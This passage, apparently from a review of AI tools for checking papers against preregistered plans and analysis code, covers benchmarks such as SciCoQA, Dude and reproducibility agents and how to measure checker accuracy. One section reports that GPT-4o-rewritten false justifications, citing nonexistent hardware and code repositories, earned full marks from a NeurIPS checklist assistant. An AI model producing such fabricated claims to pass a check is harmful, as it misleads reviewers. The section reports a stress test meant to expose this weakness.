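For events that may not have happened, Srinivasan and colleagues propose asking first whether the event occurred and then whether the authors reported it properly. Applied to changes in the primary outcome, that could look like this:

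| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the paper state whether the primary outcome changed after the trial began? | States a change; states no change; does not mention it |
| If it states a change, does it give the original outcome? | Yes; no |
| If it states a change, does it give a reason? | Yes; no |
| If it states a change, when did the investigators decide on it? | Before unblinding; after unblinding; not stated |

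Papers that say the plan did not change, or don't mention whether it did, should then go to a checker that also reads the plan. A wrong first answer in this sequence makes the later answers unreliable, as Jiang and colleagues found, so the checker should show the user every answer and the sentence it is based on.

Before using a set of questions, an editor could try them with several models on a dozen papers and rewrite any question that gets different answers for the same paper. People should still check a sample of the answers on which the models agree, because models can make the same mistake, as many did about silence in the He study.

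### Checklists that authors fill in

Some venues ask authors to complete the checklist themselves. The checklist at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has 15 questions on topics such as error bars, computing resources and access to code. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes an assistant built on GPT-4 that Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered to NeurIPS authors in 2024. The assistant compared each answer with the paper. Authors volunteered to use it, and reviewers never saw its output.

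The assistant suggested improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for each of the 234 submissions it received. About 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it found it useful. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness.

The authors seem to have changed their checklists more than their papers. In the survey, 14 planned to improve their justifications, while six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. Forty papers went through the assistant twice. Between the two checks, authors rewrote at least one justification for 39 of them and changed an answer, such as from "no" to "yes", for 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length.

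Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether the assistant would accept false justifications. They had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions, with up to three attempts and no changes to the papers. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that the paper did not mention or linked to a code repository that did not exist, and the assistant gave them full marks. The assistant was given the paper, so a more careful model might have noticed the missing hardware. But if the authors had also put the invented hardware in the paper, no model could have detected it from the text alone. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects to checklists in general for this reason, since someone who fabricated results can answer "yes" to every question.

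In a more recent trial at the machine-learning conference STAI-X 2026, authors listed the command that produces each table or figure, the expected output, and anything that others could not reproduce. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran what it could. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, report that the agent checked 133 results in 36 papers. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repair and closed all 20 after authors responded, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

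Dong and colleagues then repeated the audit on the ten papers that had received requests, using either the completed checklists or blank ones. The agent requested author action on 58.1% of results with completed checklists and 71.8% with blank ones. Some of that reduction is desirable, because an author may have a good reason for withholding private data or providing only a small demonstration. The agent could also have accepted poor excuses, and the experiment included no independent judgement of which requests were right. Still, an author who falsely claims that the code is in the repository is much more likely to be caught here than at NeurIPS, because the agent checks the repository.

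## Comparing plans and papers with analysis code

A paper can match its plan on every item and still misdescribe the analysis. The numbers in a paper usually come from a script, a program that loads the data, removes some participants and fits a statistical model. If the researchers share the script, a checker can compare what they did with what they planned and what they reported.

### An exclusion that only the code shows

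Suppose the psychologist with the sleep app files a plan with one exclusion rule and one covariate. She will exclude participants who fail an attention check, and she will adjust for age when she compares mood at four weeks. Her paper describes exactly that. Her script, in the statistical language R, has an extra line:

```r
d <- read.csv("sleep_app.csv")
d <- subset(d, attention_check == "pass")
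d <- subset(d, nights_skipped == 0)
model <- lm(mood_week4 ~ app + age, data = d)
```

The third line drops everyone who skipped a night. If people skip more nights when the app isn't helping them, dropping them makes the app look better than it is. A checker that compared the plan with the paper would return "match" for both the exclusion rule and the covariate.

The paper might still contain a clue in the regression's degrees of freedom. Suppose 200 people joined, 12 failed the attention check and 31 of the rest skipped a night. The regression then has 154 degrees of freedom (157 participants minus three estimated coefficients), while the analysis she describes would have 185, but few readers would do the subtraction needed to notice.

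Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, divide mismatches between a paper and its code into three types.

| Type | Meaning | Example from the sleep-app study |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | The paper reports mood at four weeks, but the script uses mood at eight |
| Paper omission | The code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | The script drops people who skipped a night |
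| Code omission | The paper describes a step that the code lacks | The paper adjusts for age, but the script does not |

The paper does not report the extra exclusion in the code. The exclusion is also an undisclosed deviation from the plan, because a plan that lists its exclusion rules implies that there are no others. Showing this requires the plan, the paper and the code.

Real differences can also be invisible in the text. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes another checker, reports an example from a paper about catalysts. The paper describes encoding materials as lists of 768 numbers with a language model called SciBERT, but all three relevant files in its repository load a different model, which produces lists of 384.

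Baumgärtner and Gurevych count only mismatches that change the scientific method. They exclude bugs, default settings that a user can switch to the paper's values, and routine engineering such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Excluding bugs makes sense for their purpose, but a checker for analysis plans should include them, since a bug that swaps the treatment and control groups makes the analysis depart from the plan even if the author didn't intend it.

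### How much the models find

SciCoQA, a dataset by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, contains 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers, nearly all in computer science. Of these, 42 come from GitHub issues, which are public complaints or questions about a code repository. The team collected 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers, used a small language model to pick out 232 candidates, and kept 59 after reading them. The other 50 discrepancies come from papers reporting attempts to reproduce someone else's work. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from 171 such papers, and the team kept 65. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked every remaining candidate against the paper and the code, and a person decided when they disagreed. This check reduced the combined total to 92.

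In one entry, a paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct, but the code takes the maximum instead of the average. A model with one right answer in ten therefore gets a confidence of 1 rather than 0.1.

To cover other fields, the team had GPT-5 make small changes to the code of 204 more papers, creating 543 synthetic discrepancies. Nearly half are in fields such as physics, statistics and quantitative biology. Most edits affect a few lines in a single file.

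The team then gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini found the most real discrepancies, with 43 of the 92 (46.7%) each. The table shows recall for three of the strongest models. The rows on type and position combine real and synthetic discrepancies.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real discrepancies | 41.3% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
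| Synthetic discrepancies | 70.0% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Code omissions | 70.1% | 70.1% | 62.7% |
| Differences | 68.0% | 63.8% | 56.4% |
| Paper omissions | 51.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% |
| Relevant code within the first 32,000 tokens | 77.5% | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| Relevant code after 131,000 tokens | 50.7% | 44.8% | 37.3% |

GPT-5's 70% on synthetic discrepancies is probably inflated, because GPT-5 wrote them. All three models do much worse on longer inputs. Truncation isn't the main cause, because even models that can fit nearly all of the input do worse. Length should be less of a problem for psychologists' scripts, which are usually far shorter than machine-learning repositories.

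Paper omissions matter more than code omissions for checking plans, because an unreported exclusion is a paper omission. They are also harder to find, because every script contains many details that no paper would mention, and the model has to separate these from the details the paper should have reported. With a code omission, the model can look in the code for each step the paper describes. Researchers could make checking easier by adding "we will exclude no one else" to the plan. The extra line in the psychologist's script would then contradict an explicit statement in the plan.

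The models also seem to rely partly on memory. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper and provided only the code, the eight best models' average recall of real discrepancies fell from 39.9% to 20.8%. They could find these without the paper either from descriptions in the repository or because they had seen the paper in training. Most of the top models also did worst on the newest papers, so recall could be lower for manuscripts under review, which are newer still.

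Precision was much better. For 20 papers, the team checked by hand the flags that did not match any labelled discrepancy. Of these, 48 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51 flags (94.1%) and 60 of GPT-5's 70 (85.7%) were correct. Adding the important discrepancies they identified to the existing labels gave a total of 129, more than six per paper. GPT-5 had found 66 of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53. These models' flags are therefore worth taking seriously, but a report with no flags is weak evidence that a paper has no discrepancies. Recall also matters when verdicts are used as a training reward, because it determines the chance of catching a hidden deviation.

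### Searching in both directions

A model that starts from the paper and looks for each step in the code tends to miss steps that appear only in the code. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that also starts from the code and looks for each step in the paper. It splits the work among several agents, which are copies of a language model with separate instructions and tools for searching files.

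In the search from paper to code, one agent lists the paper's checkable claims, such as "the authors adjusted for age", and looks up on the web any other publication a claim depends on. Another agent searches the repository for each claim and labels it matched, partial, mismatch or unfound, with an explanation. Two more agents then negotiate over the explanations, as described below.

To search from code to paper, one agent goes through the repository and lists notable steps that the paper's claims don't already cover. Another agent removes the trivial ones and looks for the rest in the paper. The system then merges the results. It labels a claim missing from the code as a code omission and a step missing from the paper as a paper omission. It labels partial matches and mismatches as conflicts, which are the same as differences.

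Searching in both directions creates false alarms because code is far more detailed than prose. In a paper, "adjusted for age" can be enough to describe a covariate, but the script has to specify whether age is in years or bands and how to handle people who didn't give their age.

Liu and colleagues call one resulting error *over-interpretation*. They describe it only in general terms, but the sleep-app study can illustrate it. Suppose the paper says "adjusted for age", an agent assumes that this means age in years, and the script uses ten-year bands. The agent reports a conflict, although the paper's wording is consistent with either form. In the negotiation, an agent rereads the paper, finds that it doesn't specify a form for age, and rewrites the claim to say so. The agent on the code side then rechecks the script and changes its answer to matched. The system allows two rounds of negotiation,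 and more rounds brought no further improvement.

*Over-reporting*, the corresponding error in the search from code to paper, means flagging code details that the paper didn't need to mention. Liu and colleagues give the example of INT8 quantization, which stores a model's numbers as 8-bit integers to save memory. A paper about compressing models has to mention it, but it is a side issue in a paper about a new attention architecture. Dude filters out such details in two stages. The agent that lists code steps has examples of what usually matters in each category, such as extra terms in a loss function or rules for dropping data. The agent on the paper side then removes anything with little bearing on the paper's contribution.

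Liu and colleagues tested the system on SciCoQA's 92 real discrepancies, using GPT-5.4 for every agent. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Version | Found, of 92 | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 54 | 5 | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Two-way search only | 69 | 24 | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude without negotiation | 69 | 10 | 75.0% | 87.3% |
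| Dude without filtering | 75 | 26 | 81.5% | 74.3% |
| Dude | 74 | 5 | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Filtering removed 21 false reports but also one real discrepancy. Negotiation found five more real discrepancies and removed five false reports. Across four models, the gain over a single prompt was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points. The whole system used only 7% more tokens than the single prompt.

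The single prompt's 58.7% is higher than the best result in the original SciCoQA test, but GPT-5.4 is a newer model that could search the files and the web, and a different model judged its answers. The comparison within the table is fairer. With GPT-5.5, Dude's recall rose slightly to 82.6% and its precision to 96.2%, while the single prompt reached 64.1% recall. Better models helped, but the two-way search helped more, at least up to GPT-5.5.

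The precision figures leave out valid discrepancies that SciCoQA does not list, so they are not the share of all flags that were right. The team also tried to verify everything the systems reported on 20 recent machine-learning papers. Dude found 45 valid discrepancies and made three false reports, while the single prompt found 29 and also made three false reports. The number of discrepancies that every system missed in those papers is unknown.

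Liu and colleagues also describe two typical failures. In one, Dude mistook a demonstration notebook for the official analysis and flagged it for running a single trial instead of averaging several. In the other, it missed a function that squeezes a model's outputs into the range 0 to 1, although the paper's formula leaves them unbounded. The paper doesn't mention this step, so an agent has to work out what the function does to the numbers to find the discrepancy.

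Anyone adapting Dude to analysis plans would have to change what it suppresses. Choosing age bands doesn't contradict "adjusted for age", but the psychologist may have tried the analysis with and without bands, so the right verdict is "plan silent" rather than "match". Filtering by relevance to the paper's contribution could also remove the line that drops people who skipped a night, because that line looks like routine data cleaning. The simplest fix would be to have the filter always treat exclusions, outcomes, covariates and tests as relevant.

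### When the shared code is incomplete

A paper may be correct even if it doesn't match the shared code, because different code may have produced the results. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether papers match their code in bioinformatics. Its dataset, BioCon, pairs sentences from papers with functions from 48 Python projects. It has 1,130 consistent pairs, for which three experts all agreed that the function did what the sentence described. The 5,650 inconsistent pairs combine the same sentences with other functions, some from the same project and some from different ones.

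The team trained several fairly small models on these pairs. The best classified 89.5% of the test pairs correctly, but calling every pair inconsistent would have scored 83.3%. The task is also easier than it sounds because the inconsistent pairs contain the wrong function altogether. A model only has to identify the right piece of code, not detect that it uses the wrong threshold.

Xu and colleagues then applied their best approach to 44 recently published projects. On average, it found no convincing match in the code for 22.4% of the sentences about methods. That figure is rough, because the approach averaged 79% accuracy on ten projects that people checked by hand. Some of its errors arose because it looked only inside functions and missed steps written directly in a script. This would be a serious problem in psychology, where an entire analysis, like the four lines above, may have no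 functions.

The team identified the most likely cause of each mismatch that people confirmed. In 55% of cases, the authors had apparently left out code they considered inessential, such as the code used to train a released model. Another 27% came from mistakes in development or release. For example, one paper described a loss function with two parts, but the repository had only one, and the authors confirmed that they had uploaded an old version. The remaining 18% involved code that depended on private servers or outside software.

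Almost all the examples that Xu and colleagues give are code omissions, partly because their method starts from sentences in the paper and so would never find an exclusion that the paper leaves out. The causes of code omissions suggest that an editor should respond to one by asking for the missing file before suspecting wrongdoing. A paper omission is harder to explain away, because the code contains the step.

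Jamie Cummins, who led the work on RegCheck, is developing a similar checker for statistical analyses, called CodeBot, with Nick DeVito and Malte Elson. Cummins describes it in an account published by the Bennett Institute (2026), DeVito's research group at Oxford. The three researchers call agreement between the written analysis and the code "descriptive reproducibility". Their examples of mismatches include a covariate that appears in the code but not in the manuscript, and a variable whose levels are coded the opposite way from what the authors assume. If the sleep-app script codes the app group as 0 and the control group as 1, a positive coefficient means better mood *without* the app, and a psychologist who forgot this would report the reverse of her result.

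The CodeBot team tried a prototype on published papers and open code from OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records. Cummins writes that the prototype detected discrepancies well but gives no figures. A Swiss National Science Foundation grant will fund development and evaluation for four years from 2027. CodeBot is the most relevant project for ordinary statistical work, but there is no published evidence yet of its accuracy.

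### Reading the code or running it

Someone with the data could also run the script to see whether it produces the published numbers. In the sleep-app study, the script drops the same 43 people every time, so a rerun would reproduce the paper's result exactly. Rerunning the code tests whether the numbers came from it, not whether the paper describes it correctly.

An experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, by the independent researcher Zhaohe Dong (2026), shows how the methods complement each other. For each of 74 small scientific programs that passed their tests, Dong produced a results file, a log and a report, and planted one fault in the set. The documents disagreed with one another in 49 sets, and all three contained the same wrong number in the other 25.

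A simple program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors. A language model reading the same files flagged 23 of the 25, usually by calculating the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a value should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags relied on incorrect calculations. Running the programs did not reveal four faults in which an output close to zero had changed by less than the comparison's tolerance. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 sets without planted faults, but eight of those flags were correct because Dong had accidentally introduced real errors.

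These programs were small enough for a model to do the arithmetic itself. A model couldn't do that for a regression on thousands of patients, so the only practical way to check those numbers is to run the code.

Language-model agents can now do much of that work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a 2026 benchmark, covers 16 papers that *Psychological Science* published in 2025. All had passed the journal's human-run reproducibility check. Two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked through 35 analysis tasks from these papers, once with the authors' code and once without it. The benchmark groups the numbers into targets, and an agent succeeds on a target only if it reproduces every published number in it.

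| | With the authors' code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 41.3% |

Even with working code, the agents failed on more than a quarter of the targets, so a failed rerun by an agent is weak evidence against a paper. A stricter rounding rule lowers GPT-5.5's success rate with the code to 57.4% but barely changes Claude's.

The test for a hidden exclusion is more interesting when the agent works without the author's code. An agent with only the data and the psychologist's paper would keep the people who skipped a night, analyse 188 participants and get a different answer. But these agents missed about 60% of targets in papers that people had already reproduced, so a different answer alone is very weak evidence of a hidden exclusion. Comparing the agent's script with the author's step by step would be more useful, because it would show where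 the number of participants first differs, which in the sleep-app study is at the third line.

Shared code often fails to run because of missing packages, fragile file paths or conflicting software versions, as *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) points out. Reading the code avoids these failures and doesn't require the data, which matters for studies of confidential patient records. If the agent does run the code, it should not see the published results if that can be avoided. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a benchmark of 221 tasks, reports that providing the original paper slightly improved performance but biased agents on tasks where missing data made reproduction impossible.

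### No test of plans against code

All the accuracy figures above come from comparing papers, reports or task descriptions with code. No published test seems to measure how well a checker compares a prior analysis plan with the code researchers later ran, though two recent projects come close.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) includes a tool that takes a dataset and an analysis plan and carries out the plan itself. It writes code for two independent statistical environments and freezes all of it before running anything, so it can't adjust a setting after seeing a result. It fills gaps in the plan with fourteen default rules, such as using two-sided tests with a 5% threshold. Researchers could compare their own results with its output, but the tool doesn't test whether a checker can find deviations in their script.

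*StatClaim* (2026) presents a language for writing the statistical part of a protocol as a program. Software then checks whether the planned design and test support a claim, such as a 5% false-positive rate, and under what assumptions. Plans written this way would avoid much of the ambiguity of prose, and comparing a plan with a script would mean comparing two programs, but few researchers are likely to write plans this way soon.

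The SciCoQA results may not carry over to plans. SciCoQA's real examples are mostly machine-learning code in Python, and only three of its 543 synthetic discrepancies are in R, which many psychologists and statisticians use. Plans are also vaguer than papers and contain conditions such as "if the data are skewed", which an analyst may settle without recording the choice in the script. However, a plan is short and a typical analysis script is much smaller than a research repository, so a model has less to search.

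The description of the checker's task could matter as much as the choice of model. In another of Dong's experiments, a model reviewed programs that each carried out one step of a larger scientific problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings, sometimes because they didn't solve the rest of the problem. When the instructions named the single step, it flagged 36.0%, although it also caught fewer of the defective programs (72.8% instead of 87.7%). A checker could make the same mistake when comparing a plan for three studies with the script for one, so it is better to give it only the items that the script is supposed to carry out.

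Researchers could build the missing test with fairly little effort by adapting the method used to create SciCoQA's synthetic data. They would take preregistered studies, confirm by hand that the scripts follow the plan, and then insert changes that matter, such as an extra exclusion, a dropped covariate, or a different time point. The test would also need the unaltered version of each script, since a checker that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should include some real deviations too, because models detected SciCoQA's synthetic discrepancies more easily than its real ones.

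## How accurate the checkers are and why they err

Researchers can't score a checker without knowing which discrepancies are real, and most plans and papers have no agreed list of them. Cummins and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about what a registration should specify, which dimensions to compare, and what counts as a deviation. Published accuracy figures therefore measure how well a checker agrees with particular people's judgement, or how well it finds errors that someone inserted on purpose.

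### How far people agree

Two people reading structured registry entries usually reach the same answer. In the registry test by Ying and colleagues, human raters agreed 95.0% of the time on whether an outcome had changed. About 84% of the outcomes had changed, so two raters who each answered "changed" at random 84% of the time would still agree on 73% of them. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.81, which is high.

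People agree less about papers. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Moher and colleagues in which two trained reviewers scored published trials against CONSORT. The reviewers agreed completely on explicit items such as the inclusion criteria, but their kappa for deviations from the protocol was 0.54, close to the 0.46 that Holst's raters reached when they compared registry entries with papers.

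A checker's measured accuracy can change by 20 percentage points depending on whose judgements it is compared with. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared models' judgements with those in published Cochrane reviews and with those of the study's own reviewers. One part of the assessment covers whether trialists selected the result they reported, for example by departing from their analysis plan. On that part, the models' accuracy was 73.8% against the Cochrane reviews and 93.8% against the study's reviewers. A gap this large means the two groups of people must have disagreed on at least 20% of these judgements. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, also describe such assessments as inconsistent even among experts.

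Because of this disagreement, the RegCheck team plans to evaluate its software as if it were another reviewer, aiming for it to agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) made a similar comparison on a different task, sorting software-engineering papers by research problem. Two people labelled the papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. They had 22 problems to choose from and agreed on 65.9% of 88 papers. The model agreed with one of them on 67.0% and with the other on 81.8%.

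A checker can most easily match the level of agreement between people on the questions that people find hardest. Jiang's annotators, for example, agreed at only 0.33 on whether authors had planned their adjusted analyses. A checker could match that and still be wrong much of the time, so an editor should also look at how well the people agreed.

### Three test designs

| Design | Main advantage | What it can miss |
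|---|---|---|
| Compare verdicts with human raters' | Uses real papers and real discrepancies | Discrepancies that the raters overlooked, and model errors that they accepted |
| Plant discrepancies in documents | The tester knows exactly what changed | Kinds of discrepancy that nobody thought to plant |
| Pool several checkers' findings and have experts verify them | Gives credit for real discrepancies that nobody had listed | Anything that every checker missed |

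Human raters are a weaker standard if they see the model's answer first. Ying's raters saw the registry text beside GPT-4o's answer, because the team had more than 110,000 model judgements to review and entering separate ones by hand was impractical. People tend to accept a plausible answer they have been shown, which is called automation bias. If a model is right on 85% of items and both raters accept the same third of its errors, its measured accuracy will be 90%. The raters will also agree with each other more often, so high agreement between them does not rule out the bias.

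Ying and colleagues acknowledge this problem and took some precautions. They told the raters to look for information that the model had missed or invented, and they showed the raters only GPT-4o's answer, not the final verdict from the three-model vote. But GPT-4o had one of the three votes and the other two models performed much like it, so the final verdicts probably repeated many of its mistakes. The researchers could have measured the bias by having raters label a random sample of trials without seeing any model's output.

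Disagreements between the raters had less effect on the results. Ying, Vorland and colleagues reported preliminary figures in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, before the team had resolved those disagreements. Accuracy for the separate elements of an outcome ranged from 87.2% to 94.8% in the preliminary figures and from 88.1% to 97.2% in the final paper.

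Planting discrepancies avoids most disputes about labels, and researchers can give people the same test. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into trial manuscripts, and peer reviewers found an average of three. However, planted discrepancies can be easier to find than real ones. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted discrepancies but 41.3% of the real ones. Even so, Baumgärtner and Gurevych found a correlation of 0.94 between 22 models' recall on planted and on real discrepancies. A test with planted discrepancies can therefore show which checker is better, even if it overstates the share of real discrepancies each one would find.

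The source of the test documents also affects how well a test measures accuracy. Cummins and colleagues plan to generate whole registrations and papers with a language model, and they expect the prose to be more generic than real authors' writing. Changing a few details in real papers avoids the generic prose, but the originals may already contain discrepancies. Dong warns that if test items assumed to be clean have real defects, the false-positive rate can measure the evaluator's mistakes instead of the checker's.

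Pooling the findings of several checkers gives a fuller list of real discrepancies, but the list is probably still incomplete. Baumgärtner and Gurevych verified what three models reported on 20 papers. GPT-5 found 23 discrepancies that neither of the others did, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19, and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B found 34. Because only one model found each of these, a fourth model would probably have added more. The true total is therefore likely to be above the 129 in their pool, which would make recall figures based on the pool too high. The three models also have an advantage over others tested on these papers, because their own findings helped define the right answers.

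SciCoQA's list of 92 real discrepancies may favour models in a similar way. People filtered the candidates by hand, but any real discrepancy that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then rejected would have been left off the list. Recall on the list may therefore be higher than recall on all real discrepancies.

### Precision when few outcomes have changed

Ying and colleagues' precision of 0.95 comes from a sample in which 689 of 821 correctly matched outcomes had changed. The same checker would have lower precision on a sample with fewer changes. The following is a calculation from their rounded figures, not a result they report:

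1. With recall of 0.97, the checker flagged about 668 of the 689 changed outcomes.
2. If those 668 were 95% of its flags, it raised about 703 flags, of which 35 were false.
3. Only 132 outcomes had not changed, so its specificity was about 1 − 35/132, or 0.73.
4. Among 1,000 outcomes with a base rate of 20%, it would correctly flag 194 of the 200 that had changed and wrongly flag about 213 of the 800 that had not.
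5. Its precision would then be 194 / (194 + 213), or about 48%.

A base rate of 20% is plausible, since the team planned its sample size for either 20% or 80% of outcomes having changed. But the calculation is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for precision runs from 0.89 to 0.98. With recall held at 0.97, specificity could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.90, which would put precision at a 20% base rate between about 28% and 70%.

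Many of the false flags probably concern the variable type, since one wrong element is enough to flag an unchanged outcome. Ying and colleagues report recall of 0.94 and precision of 0.89 for the variable type. About two-thirds of the matched outcomes had gained a variable type, so these figures imply a specificity of roughly 0.77, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for the measurement, metric and cutoff. An editor looking only for deviations could ignore added variable types and would probably see far fewer false flags.

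### Eleven chances of a false flag

RegCheck's clinical preset has eleven dimensions, and a mistake on any of them falsely flags a paper that followed its plan. Nobody has published RegCheck's specificity, but if it were 0.95 on every dimension and errors were independent, such a paper would have a 43% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95¹¹).

| Specificity on each dimension | Faithful papers with at least one false flag |
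|---|---|
| 0.73 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.995 | 5% |

Errors may cluster in papers that are badly written or whose text is hard to extract. Fewer faithful papers would then have a false flag, but those that did would have more flags each. The average would still be 0.55 false flags per paper (11 × 0.05). A journal that wrote to the authors of every flagged paper would send many unnecessary letters, so someone should read the quotations first.

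### Votes and repeated runs

Running a checker several times can raise recall or specificity, depending on how the user combines the answers. Suppose that a single run has recall of 0.70 and specificity of 0.95, and that errors in different runs are independent.

| Rule for flagging an item | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One run flags it | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Any of three runs flags it | 0.97 | 0.86 |
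| At least two of three runs flag it | 0.78 | 0.99 |

A majority vote looks like the best choice here because it improves both numbers. But if a single run finds fewer than half of the real discrepancies, as most models did on SciCoQA, a majority vote among independent runs lowers recall further.

Real gains are also smaller than these because different runs make the same mistakes. Dong had a model review 110 defective programs and 150 correct ones eight times each. A single review caught 10.7% of the defective programs, and the eight together caught 30.0%. If every program had had the same chance of being caught each time, the eight would have caught about 60%. They also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty pooled reviews, drawn from three sets by different models, caught 48.2% of the defective programs but flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

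Repeating a run is least useful when the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Another model in Dong's study, run at a setting that reduces randomness, changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs. Eight identical verdicts from such a model would be little better evidence than one, though a user might think they were strong evidence.

Combining different models also makes the result more consistent, but it may still be wrong. When Tsybulnik and colleagues averaged the CONSORT scores of three models, reliability rose from 0.455 to 0.715 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. This suggests another three models of the same sort would give a fairly similar average. No human scored those papers, so the study doesn't show whether the average is accurate.

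### Tracing a wrong verdict to its cause

The right fix for an error depends on where it arose, because a better model cannot restore a table that the PDF software lost. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych sorted their models' false flags by cause, misreading the code or the paper accounted for 29 of GPT-OSS 20B's 34 but only 3 of GPT-5's 10. Half of GPT-5's came from ambiguous wording in the paper, a text-recognition error, or outside code that the model had to make assumptions about. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors will probably come from the documents.

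| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or missing file | Garbled quotations, or "insufficient evidence" on many dimensions at once | Search the extracted text for several numbers that are visible in the original |
| Failed retrieval | "Insufficient evidence", although a keyword search finds the passage | Give the model the passage directly and ask again |
| Detail assumed but not stated | The explanation contains a detail that is in none of the quotations | Remove that detail from a copy of a paper that does state it, and see whether the model still reports it |
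| Correlated answers | Several dimensions repeat one mistake | Judge each dimension in a separate call, then change the order |
| Wrong reference label | The quotations support the checker's verdict and contradict the label | Have an expert judge the item without seeing either answer |

Working down the table in order makes sense because a damaged file can look like a retrieval failure. Suppose a checker reports that the sleep-app paper gives no sample size. If the number is missing from the extracted text, the file is the problem. If the number is in the text but not in the retrieved passages, the search missed it. If the model received the passage and still missed the number, the user should check the model or its instructions. Even a model that receives the whole document can overlook a passage, especially in a long input, which is why Ying and colleagues left out some registry fields.

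When a checker assumes a missing detail, the error is harder to notice because the verdict sounds well supported. If the sleep-app paper gives the time point only as "at follow-up", a checker might assume the planned four weeks and return "match" instead of "report silent". *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment* found a bias in this direction when models assessed whether papers reported responsible research practices. The models were right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a single human reviewer, but their accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the practice. They made more errors when a paper did not report the practice, so a test set should include many papers with missing details.

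Separate calls like RegCheck's are not always the best solution to correlated answers. Ying and colleagues got more accurate comparisons when the model processed all of a trial's outcomes, from both versions of the entry, in one call. Outcomes in the same trial can resemble each other, so processing them together may help the model tell them apart. Developers should probably try both approaches. If the same mistake persists in separate calls, the calls may share a faulty passage or definition.

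Reference labels can be wrong because the underlying document does not determine the correct answer. In Dong's study, 57 of the 110 defective programs went undetected in every reading in the first three sets of reviews. Two language models later judged that, for 44 of the 57, the written specification did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. No human checked those judgements, but if they are right, many of the apparent misses were reasonable. A checker's apparent miss would be reasonable in the same way if someone had labelled a paper as deviating from a plan that was too vague to rule out the reported analysis.

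If the only possible verdicts are "deviation" and "no deviation", rechecking only the items on which a checker and a label disagree can raise the checker's score but never lower it. Each corrected label turns an apparent error into a right answer, while items that the checker and the label both got wrong still count as correct. A fair recheck also covers a random sample of the items on which they agree.

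The scoring can also go wrong, especially if a language model does it. In SciCoQA, GPT-OSS 20B decided whether each reported discrepancy matched one on the list. Its F1 against human judgement was 87.5%, compared with 70.0% for Qwen3 32B. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also suspect that GPT-OSS 20B favoured its own findings when scoring.

### Validating a checker before use

A journal or research team can get useful estimates of a checker's recall and specificity from about 30 papers. Checking each paper on eleven dimensions gives 330 items. At a base rate of 20%, 66 of them would contain discrepancies and 264 would not. If recall were 0.80 and specificity 0.95, the margins of error would be about 10 and 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because items from the same paper are not independent.

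1. **Write the definitions and fix the settings.** Decide what counts as a deviation before anyone labels a paper. Scienceverse notes, for example, that a planned and an achieved sample size may differ by a single data point. Then fix the model and the prompt. In Dong's study, one extra sentence in the reviewer's instructions raised recall by 31 percentage points and false flags by 21.
2. **Choose realistic papers.** They should resemble the papers the checker will be used on, and the developers should not have used any of them to write the prompts. Include some of the vague plans that van den Akker and colleagues found to be common.
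3. **Label them without the checker.** Two people should judge every item independently, without seeing any model output, and record how often they agree. A third person can settle the differences.
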